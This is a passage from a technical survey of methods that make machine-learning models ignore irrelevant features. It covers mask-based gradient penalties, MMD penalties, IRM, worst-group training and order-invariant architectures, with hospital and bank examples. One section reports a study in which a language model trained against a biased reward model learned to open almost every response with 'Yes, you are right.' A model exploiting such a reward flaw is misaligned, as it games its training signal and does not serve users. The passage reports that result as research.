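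The combined methods gained most on the digits, where half of every image is irrelevant. The gradient penalty alone made the network less sensitive to both the decoy and the digit. Interval bounds kept the network sensitive to the digit but did not fully suppress the decoy. With gradient search alone, raising κ from 0.1 to 3 increased average accuracy from 19.1 to 67.6 percent.

The ISIC results are less clear. Each figure averages three training runs, and the worst-group accuracy of the gradient penalty had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs. The networks recognised more harmless lesions without a patch, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6 percent with ordinary training to 63.2 percent with the gradient penalty and 70.4 percent with gradient search and the penalty combined. Some loss is to be expected, since the absence of a patch had been a helpful clue that a lesion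 was cancerous.

Another of the ISIC tests comes close to measuring invariance directly, which worst-group accuracy doesn't do. Heo and colleagues took non-cancerous images with a patch and filled the patch with a plain colour similar to skin. Accuracy fell from 99.0 to 62.2 percent for the network trained with gradient search, and from 98.5 to 81.6 percent for the one trained with interval bounds. When the gradient penalty was added to interval bounds, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 82.5 percent, so removing the patch still changed the answer for at least 17 percent of the images. These figures also varied widely between runs, but they fall far short of meeting a contract that the patch must not affect the answer.

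On ISIC, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, with interval bounds 2.2 times, and with gradient search 4.9 times. Combining the penalty with interval bounds took 3.5 times as long, and combining it with gradient search took 7.0 times as long. Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for networks with a few layers.

### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

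Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to the gradient but check it throughout a region around each example. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its loss function for one example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where the maximum is over all changes ξ to the masked features that are smaller than ε. In the marker example, the gradient is zero at 0 and 1 but reaches 0.45 at a brightness of 0.5. A region that extends that far from each training image would therefore produce a penalty.

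If the maximum gradient with respect to the masked features is δ over the region, moving those features a distance r within it changes the output by at most δ · r. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound by assuming that a small gradient must also change slowly, which is not true in general. Their explanation of why R4 should outperform the method of Heo and colleagues depends on this assumption, so the experiments are better evidence that it does.

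R4 also has three variants. The random variant samples several changes to the masked features and keeps the worst. The adversarial variant searches for the worst change step by step. Both can underestimate the maximum gradient. The certified variant uses interval arithmetic to bound the gradient, so it can only overestimate the maximum. If the bounds are close to zero for every masked feature, they prove that the output hardly changes within the region. Like the certificates from Heo and colleagues' method, this proof covers one example and the changes its mask allows.

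Unlike the loss function above, the formulas that Ghitu and colleagues give for the variants measure how much the gradient changes within the region, not how large it is. If the pneumonia score rose steadily by 0.3 as the marker brightened, the gradient would be the same everywhere and these formulas would give a penalty of zero. An implementation of R4 should therefore penalize the size of the gradient as well.

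Ghitu and colleagues compared the variants with earlier methods on six datasets. The table covers four, again with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. Their version of Decoy-MNIST has only a small patch in the corner, so its scores are not comparable with those in the previous table. Decoy-DERM adds a similar patch to pictures of skin lesions.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST (corner patch) | Decoy-DERM | ISIC | Plant leaves |
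|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 / 22.4% | 50.3 / 48.4% | 82.0 / 51.7% | 70.8 / 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2 / 85.4% | 68.4 / 68.3% | 72.5 / 63.0% | 74.5 / 64.8% |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 93.1 / 88.1% | 70.2 / 70.1% | 83.3 / 70.9% | 76.5 / 76.0% |
| R4, random | 93.3 / 88.9% | 71.1 / 69.5% | 87.3 / 78.2% | 67.2 / 66.5% |
| R4, adversarial | 93.5 / 89.5% | 72.3 / 70.5% | 85.7 / 66.7% | 79.6 / 79.2% |
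| R4, certified | 97.0 / 94.7% | 78.2 / 78.1% | 85.4 / 71.5% | 82.7 / 82.3% |

The experiments on the other two datasets use larger networks, for which the paper reports no certified results. In one dataset, every positive film review in the training set begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while in the test set one of the two names appears at a random position. The researchers masked words from a list of known spurious ones, and the random and adversarial variants replaced them with other words from the list. Ordinary training scored 50.0 percent, the gradient penalty 71.4 percent and the adversarial variant 86.8 percent. On the other dataset, a small set of photographs called Salient ImageNet, the adversarial variant matched the 99.1 percent accuracy of ordinary training and depended less on the masked parts of the pictures.

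The paper claims that R4 consistently makes 20 percent fewer errors than the best earlier methods. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by about 6 points on average. On the two decoy image sets, the leaves, and the film reviews, the best variant of R4 made 25 to 56 percent fewer errors than the best earlier method. On ISIC, average error fell by only 8 percent, because a version of the gradient penalty that averages gradients over noisy copies had already reached 86.2 percent. No variant was best on every dataset. On the leaves, the random variant had a lower average accuracy than ordinary training, although its worst-group accuracy was higher. The certified variant also lost accuracy quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers, so a hospital would probably have to retune it for each new network.

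### Better heatmaps without better behaviour

Developers often check whether a gradient penalty has worked by looking at a heatmap of the pixels the network responds to most. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested whether a better heatmap means the network has stopped using a shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. Their masks marked the clothing, and everything outside the mask counted as irrelevant.

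Two of their methods penalised heatmaps that didn't match the mask. These raised the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer matched the label. Another method also trained the network on copies of the images in which a plain colour replaced everything except the clothing. It improved the heatmaps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test images without the shortcut correlation, which favours every method and makes the 1.6-point gain even less impressive.

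They did not test R4 or the worst-case training of Heo and colleagues. But the results support changing the irrelevant pixels during training, since the more successful method also did this. For the hospital, the results mean that a heatmap focused on the lungs is poor evidence that the marker no longer matters. Swapping markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, is a much better check.

### How many masks, and how accurate

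Drawing masks takes time, so a hospital will want to know how few it needs. Ross and colleagues made a network switch rules with masks on about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of a simple artificial dataset. Fifty masks were enough when every batch of training images included some of them. Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20 percent of the examples can be enough for R4. On Decoy-MNIST, the worst-group accuracy of the certified variant fell only when there were no masks.

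A network uses the same parameters for every image, so learning to ignore a corner patch in some images can carry over to the rest. This is easiest when the irrelevant feature looks similar in every image, as it does in Decoy-MNIST. Hospital markers vary more, so masks for 20 percent of the images may not be enough.

The test also raises doubts about how much the masks contributed to earlier results. In a first version, Ghitu and colleagues removed masks but left weight decay at its tuned setting, and the accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed. Much of the benefit attributed to masks may therefore have come from smoothing. In the published comparison, they reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. The earlier methods then got worse quickly, but this design disadvantages any method that relies on weight decay.

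Errors in the masks can do more harm than missing masks. Ghitu and colleagues enlarged some masks, shrank others, shifted some slightly and moved some to the wrong place. Enlarged masks did the most damage, because they also trained the network to ignore relevant features. A mask that extends from the marker into the lung could likewise train the network to ignore signs of disease. Shrunken masks had little effect on R4. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that people should prioritize the quality of masks over their number.

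### Where masks come from

A program can draw the masks when the irrelevant feature is easy to recognise, such as the coloured patches in ISIC, the background behind a leaf or words on a list. For the full Salient ImageNet collection, researchers used the activity of individual neurons to find candidate regions, and people then judged which were relevant. This produced masks for 52,521 images in 232 classes.

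Ross and colleagues also suggest a way to start without masks. Developers train one network, mask the features with the largest gradients and train a second network that has to use other features. They repeat this until accuracy drops, and an expert then chooses the network with the most sensible rule. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already ignored the grey squares, but by the last round some networks had started to use them again.

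A mask can cover only what a person or program has found. Zech and colleagues showed that most regions of an X-ray reveal which hospital took it, so a network that learns to ignore the marker may use the image border instead. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite a 2023 study in which suppressing one shortcut made networks rely more on others. Some shortcuts are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that networks can predict sex and race from brain scans, although doctors generally can't identify the features that would let them do so. It proposes a program that searches for image regions linked to such attributes. The results could help people decide where to put masks, but someone would still have to judge whether those regions also contain signs of disease.

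### Why a mask cannot express tone

Some attributes have no region to mask. A colour cast, for example, affects every pixel, including those of the object the network should recognise. In the experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, training on the clothing alone helped less against this shortcut because the clothing had the same cast.

Tone is a similar problem for the bank. In "You people charged me TWICE, sort it out NOW", the capitals in "TWICE" convey anger, but the word describes the error. Masking the word teaches the model to ignore the number of charges, while leaving it unmasked means the model can still use the capitals.

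A polite version would also use different words in a different order. A mask lets only selected words change and keeps the others in place, so no mask on the angry complaint could represent its change into "You charged me twice, please correct this". Masks work better for customers' names, which the bank can find with a list and replace without changing the rest of the complaint. For tone, the bank can label each whole complaint, such as angry or calm, and use those labels in training.

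## Training from data that records the irrelevant attribute

A mask can't mark the tone of a complaint, but the bank's staff can record whether each complaint is angry or calm. Each training example then consists of an input X, a label Y and the attribute Z, which here is the tone. Veitch and colleagues use these records to penalise a model during training if the distribution of its outputs varies with Z. Their method doesn't require rewritten complaints, and the trained model doesn't need the tone as an input.

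### Measuring the difference between two groups

Comparing average outputs would miss some differences. If a model gives every calm complaint an urgency score of 0.5, but gives half of the angry ones 0 and the other half 1, the averages are equal although the model clearly treats the groups differently. Veitch and colleagues therefore use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions. Its square is

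MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are random outputs from one group, b and b′ are random outputs from the other, and k measures similarity. With the Gaussian k that they use, the similarity is 1 for equal outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The MMD is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if outputs resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group.

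Training then minimises

(average loss) + λ · (penalty),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty comes in two versions:

- The overall penalty is the MMD between the outputs for Z = 0 and the outputs for Z = 1.
- The within-label penalty calculates this MMD separately for the examples with each label and adds the results.

Training estimates the penalty on each batch of examples, so a batch needs enough examples of every kind. If 2 percent of complaints are angry but not urgent, a batch of 64 contains about one of them, while a batch of 1,024, the size Veitch and colleagues used, contains about 20.

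### Why the choice of penalty matters

Suppose half of the complaints are urgent (Y = 1), half are angry (Z = 1), and Y equals Z in only 30 percent of cases:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 15% | 35% |
| Calm | 35% | 15% |

A perfect model outputs "urgent" for 30 percent of the angry complaints and 70 percent of the calm ones, so the overall penalty is positive. The within-label penalty is zero, because the model outputs "urgent" for every urgent complaint and no others, whatever the tone.

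The overall penalty can even push the model towards using tone. Consider a model that ignores tone and flags a share t of the urgent complaints and a share u of the others. It flags 0.3t + 0.7u of the angry complaints and 0.7t + 0.3u of the calm ones. These rates are equal only if t = u, so its flags must be unrelated to urgency. A model that uses tone can flag both groups at the same rate and still be right 80 percent of the time, by flagging some angry complaints that aren't urgent and missing some calm ones that are.

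The within-label penalty is right if the label causes the input, as the earlier section on causal graphs explained. If the input causes the label and a confounder links the label to Z, the overall penalty is right, and an invariant model can't predict the label perfectly because it can't account for the confounder's effect on it. The bank therefore has to find out how its labels were produced. If staff rated urgency after reading each complaint, the text caused the label. If the label records whether the customer had a bill due that day, the customer's situation caused the text.

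### Experiments on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by training BERT with different values of λ. Their first experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry with an artificial irrelevant attribute, Z. They set Z at random for each review and added "xxxxx" to common words such as "the" if Z was 1, or "yyyyy" if it was 0. They selected reviews so that 30 percent paired a positive rating with Z = 1 or a negative one with Z = 0. This left 13,315 reviews for training and 3,699 for testing.

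Swapping the endings produced exact counterfactual pairs. The opinion behind a rating shapes the text, so the within-label penalty matches the causal structure. With this penalty, the share of predictions that changed after a swap fell to 1.4 percent. The lowest share with the overall penalty was 2.8 percent, and a strong overall penalty made accuracy very low.

In the second experiment, Z was the real sentiment of a review, recorded by its star rating. One model predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, a case where the text causes the label. The other predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing", where the product causes the text. The researchers made test pairs by swapping positive and negative adjectives from fixed lists, which changes only part of a review's sentiment. In both cases, models with a lower value of the matching MMD changed their predictions less. The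 overall penalty made the "Clothing" model more sensitive to the swaps, which fits the argument that this penalty can reward a model for using Z.

### Performance when the correlation changes

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant model on the training distribution is also the best invariant model on every causally compatible distribution. The theorem holds for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

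When the label causes the input, the proof uses Bayes' rule. An invariant model can use only the Z-free part of the input, so the best one outputs the probability of the label given that part. This probability depends on how common each label is and how often each label produces that Z-free part, and both stay fixed across compatible distributions. For example, if "gripping" appears in 40 percent of positive film reviews and 10 percent of negative ones in every genre, and the two labels are equally common, a review with the word is positive with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent. This figure stays the same if more of the positive reviews are for horror films and fewer are for comedies. But if only 20 percent of all reviews were positive, the figure would drop to 50 percent, which is why compatible distributions must have the same label frequencies.

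If the input causes the label and there is a confounder, the theorem requires the effects of the confounder and the Z-free part on the label to be additive. Otherwise, the confounder could change how the Z-free part relates to the label. For example, if a detailed description made book reviews more helpful but shoe reviews less helpful, a model trained mostly on shoe reviews would learn the wrong rule for books.

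The theorem covers exactly invariant models, but the penalties produce only approximately invariant ones, so the evidence about those models comes from experiments. In the training reviews, sentiment matched the label in 30 percent of cases, and the test reviews had other rates. Ordinary models lost accuracy rapidly as the rate rose. At 80 percent, the ordinary helpfulness model did worse than guessing. A rule that predicts the opposite of the sentiment is right 70 percent of the time in training but only 20 percent of the time on that test. Models with a small value of the matching MMD did better on the shifted tests and somewhat worse on data like the training set.

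A third experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Second sentences with words such as "not" are much more likely to have the label "contradiction", so Z recorded whether such a word was present. The writers of these sentences were given the label first, so the label caused the text. The within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst of the six combinations of label and Z, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The overall penalty didn't help. When the within-label penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same answer and accuracy in the worst combination fell to zero, so developers have to check accuracy as they raise λ.

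Veitch and colleagues also identify a case where their method discards too much. If older customers write more angrily than younger ones and complain about different things, tone is correlated with the subject of the complaint. An invariant model could still use the subject, but the penalty would discourage this.

### The penalty in reward models

Researchers have since applied the penalties to reward models, which score a language model's responses so that training can reinforce the good ones. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses, one that people chose and one they rejected. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the overall penalty with a within-label version that treats chosen and rejected responses separately. For an attribute with many values, such as length, they sorted responses into bins and added up the MMD between every pair of bins.

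In one test, "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response 80 percent of the time and the rejected one 20 percent of the time. After training with an ordinary reward model, Llama-3 8B used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses to 92.67 percent of the test prompts. The overall penalty reduced this to 62.64 percent and the within-label penalty to 19.78 percent. As with the complaints, the gap may arise because even a perfect reward model would score responses with the phrase higher on average, and the overall penalty would count that difference against it. The user's suggested answer was always correct in these prompts, so the experiment does not test whether either penalty makes the model less likely to agree with users who are wrong.

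The within-label penalty sometimes did worse than the overall one. When Wang and colleagues trained models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, average accuracy on reviews without the spurious concept was 74 percent with an ordinary reward model, 61 percent with the within-label penalty and 88 percent with the overall one. On Amazon reviews, the within-label penalty did better and the overall one barely changed accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses the penalty as a baseline for a newer method.

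### Training on counterfactual pairs

The bank can also train the loan model on pairs directly, by copying each application once per channel, keeping the label and training on all the copies. The channel then has no link with default in the training data, because every application appears equally often with each channel. The rule with the lowest expected loss on these data ignores the channel, though a network may not learn that rule exactly. The bank can also add a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs for copies of the same application. As Veitch and colleagues note, this targets invariance itself and avoids the gap between invariance and its statistical signature. But it is hard to make copies that differ only in an attribute such as tone.

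Most of the evidence on such data concerns a different kind of pair, in which a small edit changes the correct label. A model trained on these pairs learns which features matter. Veitch and colleagues cite two papers from 2020–21, one that used pairs with different labels and one that used an image generator, and both found better performance on new kinds of data.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding edited examples to the training data did not improve generalization more than adding the same number of ordinary examples. They trained the language model RoBERTa separately on three sets of sentence pairs from SNLI: 1,700 original examples, the same examples plus edited versions (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary examples. On MNLI, a similar dataset, the model trained on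 the edited set did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals but no better than the one trained on the ordinary set. It did worse than both on a test that added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Editors change features that matter, but a model trained on their edits may fail to learn other useful features that they left alone. The edits can also strengthen existing spurious correlations. If editors usually reverse a film review by changing its adjectives, for example, the model may learn little from the rest of the text. These results cast doubt on whether label-changing edits improve accuracy on other data. The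 experiments didn't test whether copies with the same label, such as the bank's, reduce violations of an invariance contract.

More recently, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and marked those where the difference should not affect the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the responses of a model based on Qwen3-4B more helpful but increased the differences between groups. One cause was the reward model, which scored the same response differently depending on the person described in the prompt.

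Their most direct remedy penalised differences between the next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on tests with fixed answers, such as yes or no, but in free text the model inserted short demographic phrases and its two responses diverged. Another remedy did best when three other language models judged the results. It scored both sets of responses under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", and pushed their average scores closer together. All the remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. The best one also constrains an average, so two responses can have equal scores while giving different advice.

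### Invariant risk minimization

Sometimes the data record where each example came from but no particular attribute. A hospital network might know which site took each X-ray without knowing what distinguishes the sites' images. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for this case. IRM splits the model into a representation φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It solves

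minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ) over φ and w, where w is the best classifier on φ in every environment e.

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, here one hospital. The constraint is meant to keep only features whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment. With cross-entropy loss and no restriction on w, it becomes Y ⊥ E | φ(X), where E is the environment, so patients with the same features must be equally likely to have pneumonia at every hospital.

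Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, repeats an example from the original paper. The number X₁ has variance v, Y is X₁ plus noise with variance v, and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. Each environment has its own v. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is always X₁, but the best prediction from both numbers is

X₁/(v + 1) + X₂ · v/(v + 1),

which changes with v. IRM therefore keeps X₁ and discards X₂, which is an effect of Y.

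The example also shows that requiring invariance can make a model less accurate in some environments. A model fitted to both numbers where v = 9 has a mean squared error of 0.9 there, while the invariant model's error is 9, ten times as large. If v falls to 0.1, the fitted model's error is 0.81 and the invariant model's is 0.1.

IRM can also accept a shortcut if the training data covers too few environments. Suppose X-rays carry two marks, A and B, at two hospitals where half the patients have pneumonia. At the first hospital, A matches the diagnosis 90 percent of the time and B 70 percent. At the second, these rates are reversed. If the two marks err independently, the probability of pneumonia at either hospital is about 95 percent when both marks point to it, 50 percent when only one does, and about 5 percent when neither does. The number of marks pointing to pneumonia therefore satisfies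 IRM's condition exactly, although neither mark has anything to do with the lungs. A third hospital where each mark was right 90 percent of the time would expose the shortcut, because the probability of pneumonia when both marks point to it would be about 99 percent there.

Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, writes that the evidence for its superiority over ordinary training "was limited", and cites three papers from 2021, including one of his own. He attributes this to labels containing too little information to identify an invariant mechanism, and to an optimisation problem so hard that developers have to use approximations. He now proposes to apply the idea to language models after training, by asking a question from several perspectives, such as those of different medical specialists, and keeping what the answers have in common. The proposal is a sketch without experiments. He also warns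 that different prompts to one model can't reveal an error that runs through all its training data.

### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) take another approach, called distributionally robust optimisation. They divide the data into groups by label and attribute and minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max over g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g].

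For example, a set of 1,000 X-rays might contain 450 with pneumonia and marker A, 450 with healthy lungs and marker B, and 50 of each remaining combination. A network that uses only the marker is 90 percent accurate overall but always wrong in the two small groups. Ordinary training can produce such a network, while worst-group training gives those groups more weight.

A large network can satisfy the objective by memorising training examples. Lopez-Paz describes an image classifier that learns "green means cow" and memorises the few training pictures of cows on beaches. Its training loss is low in every group, so worst-group training has little left to correct, but the classifier still fails on new pictures of cows on beaches. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stress in their paper's title the importance of regularization, which covers methods such as weight decay that discourage memorising.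 Their measure, worst-group accuracy, is still used, for example in Ghitu and colleagues' 2025 comparison of mask-based methods.

### Evidence about individual pairs

The MMD penalties constrain distributions, and Fawkes and Evans proved that no independence condition of this kind limits how often individual pairs disagree. They also proved that, for discrete variables, a causal model picked at random from those that satisfy the independences has probability zero of being invariant. But training doesn't pick models at random, and in the experiments on reviews the matching penalty did make outputs more stable on pairs.

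*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) groups responses by length and finds that its reward model's average score hardly varies between the groups, but shortening a particular response could still change its score a great deal.

High accuracy in every group does limit how often a model can give different outputs for the two members of a pair. If both members have the same correct label and the outputs differ, at least one output is wrong. A model with 95 percent accuracy on both angry and calm urgent complaints can therefore give different outputs on at most 10 percent of pairs of urgent complaints. This assumes that calm complaints rewritten angrily would resemble real angry ones with the same label, which follows if the label causes the text and nothing else links tone to content. The bound holds however the bank trained the model, but it can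 show that the model meets a contract allowing violations on 1 percent of pairs only if accuracy is at least 99.5 percent in each group.

IRM provides no comparable evidence, because its condition compares the patients at one hospital with those at another and doesn't define what the same patient's X-ray would have looked like at the other hospital.

Training on pairs comes closest to the contract, but low disagreement on the training pairs may only mean that the model has memorised them. The bank therefore has to hold some pairs back and apply the binomial bound from the section on statistical guarantees to those. In the experiment with artificial word endings, predictions changed on 1.4 percent of the 3,699 test reviews, or about 52, which gives an upper bound of about 1.8 percent on the violation rate with 95 percent confidence. Even that model, trained with exact pairs and the right penalty,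 would fail a contract that allows violations on at most 1 percent of pairs.

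## Architectures that meet the requirement by construction

Training can make violations rarer, but the bank has to test or verify the model again after each retraining. Some designs satisfy the contract whatever the model's parameter values, so one proof about the design covers every version the bank trains with that design.

### Deleting the feature

Let r(x) be application x without its channel field, and let h be any model. The design is

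F(x) = h(r(x)).

The copies x[c] and x[c′] differ only in channel, so r(x[c]) = r(x[c′]). The model h therefore receives the same input for both copies and returns the same score. Deleting the channel still allows every model that the contract permits, since a model that gives equal scores for all three channels already depends only on the other fields. Proxies for the channel, such as the broker's fee, remain in the input.

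Deleting an input field works only when the information the model should ignore has its own field. Deletion can't make a language model ignore the order of a question's options, because the options have to appear in some order.

### Averaging over every version

Symmetrization runs an arbitrary model f on every permitted version of the input and averages the outputs:

F(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(g·x), summed over every transformation g in G.

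Here |G| is the number of transformations in G. G should be a group, which means that applying two of its transformations in a row equals applying a single one from G, and that G contains the reverse of each. If the input is first changed by a transformation t from G, the model averages f(g·t·x) over every g. As g runs through G, g·t equals each member of G exactly once. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so F(t·x) = F(x).

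Suppose the bank asks a language model whether the cards, loans or fraud team should handle a complaint. Three options have six orderings:

| Order in the prompt | Cards | Loans | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, loans, fraud | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Cards, fraud, loans | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Loans, cards, fraud | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Loans, fraud, cards | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Fraud, cards, loans | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
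| Fraud, loans, cards | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

A single run always picks the team listed first. The average picks fraud regardless of the order of the options, because the program runs the same six prompts every time. A majority vote over the six answers would end in a three-way tie.

K options have K! orderings, so covering them all takes 24 runs for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Using only the K rotations of the list takes fewer runs, but the result depends on the starting order. In the table, fraud averages 0.433 over the rotations of "cards, loans, fraud" and 0.467 over the rotations of "cards, fraud, loans".

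### Mapping every input to one standard form

Canonicalization needs only one run. A function c first converts the input to a standard form that is the same for every permitted version, so c(g·x) = c(x). The design is F(x) = f(c(x)), and

F(g·x) = f(c(g·x)) = f(c(x)) = F(x).

The bank could sort the teams alphabetically, so that the model always receives "cards, fraud, loans". According to the table, it would then choose cards, but if the bank sorted from Z to A, it would choose loans. Both designs satisfy the contract, but the answer still depends on an arbitrary convention. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in two language models trained on multiple-choice decisions. Reversing the alphabetical order changed 7.2 percent of one model's answers and 8.5 percent of the other's, without changing accuracy.

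A separate program has to do the sorting. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a standard decoder transformer, the design behind most language models, can't learn to restore a shuffled sequence even when the input describes the shuffle. Restoring the order would mean moving at least one item to an earlier position, but earlier positions in these models receive no information from later ones.

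A small change in a numerical input can cause a large change in the standard form that the model receives. Suppose that (a, b) and (−a, −b) should count as the same input, and that c, which computes the standard form, flips both signs whenever the first number is negative. Then (0.001, 5) stays as it is, but (−0.001, 5) becomes (0.001, −5).

No choice of c avoids this. Any c multiplies each pair by 1 or −1. As a pair moves along a half circle around (0, 0), from (a, b) to (−a, −b), a continuous c can't switch between 1 and −1, yet it must use opposite signs at the two ends to return the same form. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves the general result that no continuous canonicalization exists for n points in d dimensions that may be rotated and reflected together, if n is greater than d. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and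 Equivariant Learning* (2024) adds that a standard form can take a lot of computation to find, for example for a graph whose nodes may be numbered in any order. Its framework therefore allows an input to have several standard forms.

### Equivariant layers and pooling

A network can also carry the transformation through its layers and remove it at the end. If each layer L is equivariant, so that L(g·x) = g·L(x), and a final pooling step P gives P(g·z) = P(z), then

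P(L₂(L₁(g·x))) = P(L₂(g·L₁(x))) = P(g·L₂(L₁(x))) = P(L₂(L₁(x))).

Ordinary convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the image's edge. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended them to groups that include rotations. Their layer compares a small pattern ψ with the image x in every position and orientation:

(x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ x(p) · ψ(g⁻¹p), summed over all pixels p,

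where g is a combination of a shift and a quarter turn. If someone first transforms the image by t, pixel p holds the value x(t⁻¹p). Substituting p = tq turns the sum into Σ x(q) · ψ((t⁻¹g)⁻¹q), which is the original layer's output at t⁻¹g. The layer therefore returns the same numbers in different places.

This suits photographs of skin lesions, which have no correct orientation. Suppose ψ detects a light area above a dark one, and its four orientations give 5, 1, −5 and −1 at some point. After a quarter turn of the photograph, the values at the corresponding point are −1, 5, 1 and −5. Max pooling over the four orientations gives 5 both times. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) describes a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has this kind of convolutional structure.

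For a set of items, the group consists of all reorderings. A network called Deep Sets computes

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)),

where φ and ρ are networks. The bank could use it on a customer's credit cards, with φ turning each card's details into numbers and ρ turning their total into a score. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the score doesn't depend on the order, whatever the parameters of φ and ρ.

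### Language models that ignore the order of options

Attention layers in a language model update each token with a weighted sum over other tokens. Order enters this sum only through the position numbers attached to the tokens and through the causal mask, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, change both. In their method, Set-Based Prompting, every option starts at the same position number, and tokens in one option can't use tokens in another. The proof that the order of the options no longer matters has three cases:

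- A token before the options never uses them.
- A token inside an option uses only the text before the list and its own option, and neither changes when the options move.
- A token after the list uses every option, but each option keeps its position numbers, so the weighted sum has the same terms.

The same argument applies to every layer. Labels such as "A" and "B" would reintroduce the order, so the prompt must not contain them.

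The second change also keeps each option's words together. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) describes a model with shared position numbers in which all prompt tokens can attend to one another. This model can't distinguish praise for Paris and criticism of London from the reverse, because "great" and "awful" have the same position number.

Set-Based Prompting needs no training, but it gives the model input of a kind absent from its training data. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed between that of the worse and the better of two orderings for every model that McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested except Llama 3 8B Instruct. The method works much less well on newer models. Teng and colleagues measured accuracies of 48.1 and 50.9 percent with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, while the same models reached about 78 and 80 percent after training on ordinary prompts.

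In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on the new format with a loss that is zero only if the correct answer's average log-probability exceeds that of the best wrong answer by a set margin. Accuracy improved with this loss, including on two question sets not used in training, but fell with the usual cross-entropy loss.

In Set-LLM, Egressy and Stühmer also let prompt tokens attend to later ones, except from one option to another, and then train the model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, an ordinary trained Gemma 2B averaged 55.2 percent over all orderings but answered only 23.7 percent of questions correctly in every ordering. Set-LLM scored 57.8 percent regardless of order. A majority vote over all orderings of the ordinary model scored 58.9 percent but needed 24 runs for a four-option question. With some extra training, Set-LLM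 beat the majority vote in 16 of the 20 combinations of five models and four datasets.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of methods. Decision models take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in one run, without writing any text. On one task, the worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's decision service was 97.8 percent of its average accuracy with four options, but only 44.2 percent with 151. Liu and colleagues built a small decision model from Qwen3-1.7B and tried eight remedies on it. The table shows some of the results, averaged over seven datasets.

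| Method | Average accuracy | Correct in every order tested | Tokens processed, relative to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 67.9% | 57.5% | 1 |
| Training on shuffled orders (two passes) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 1 |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 65.2% | about 8 |
| Shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5% | 68.5% | 14 to 32 |
| Options encoded without the question | 60.5% | 60.5% | 1 |
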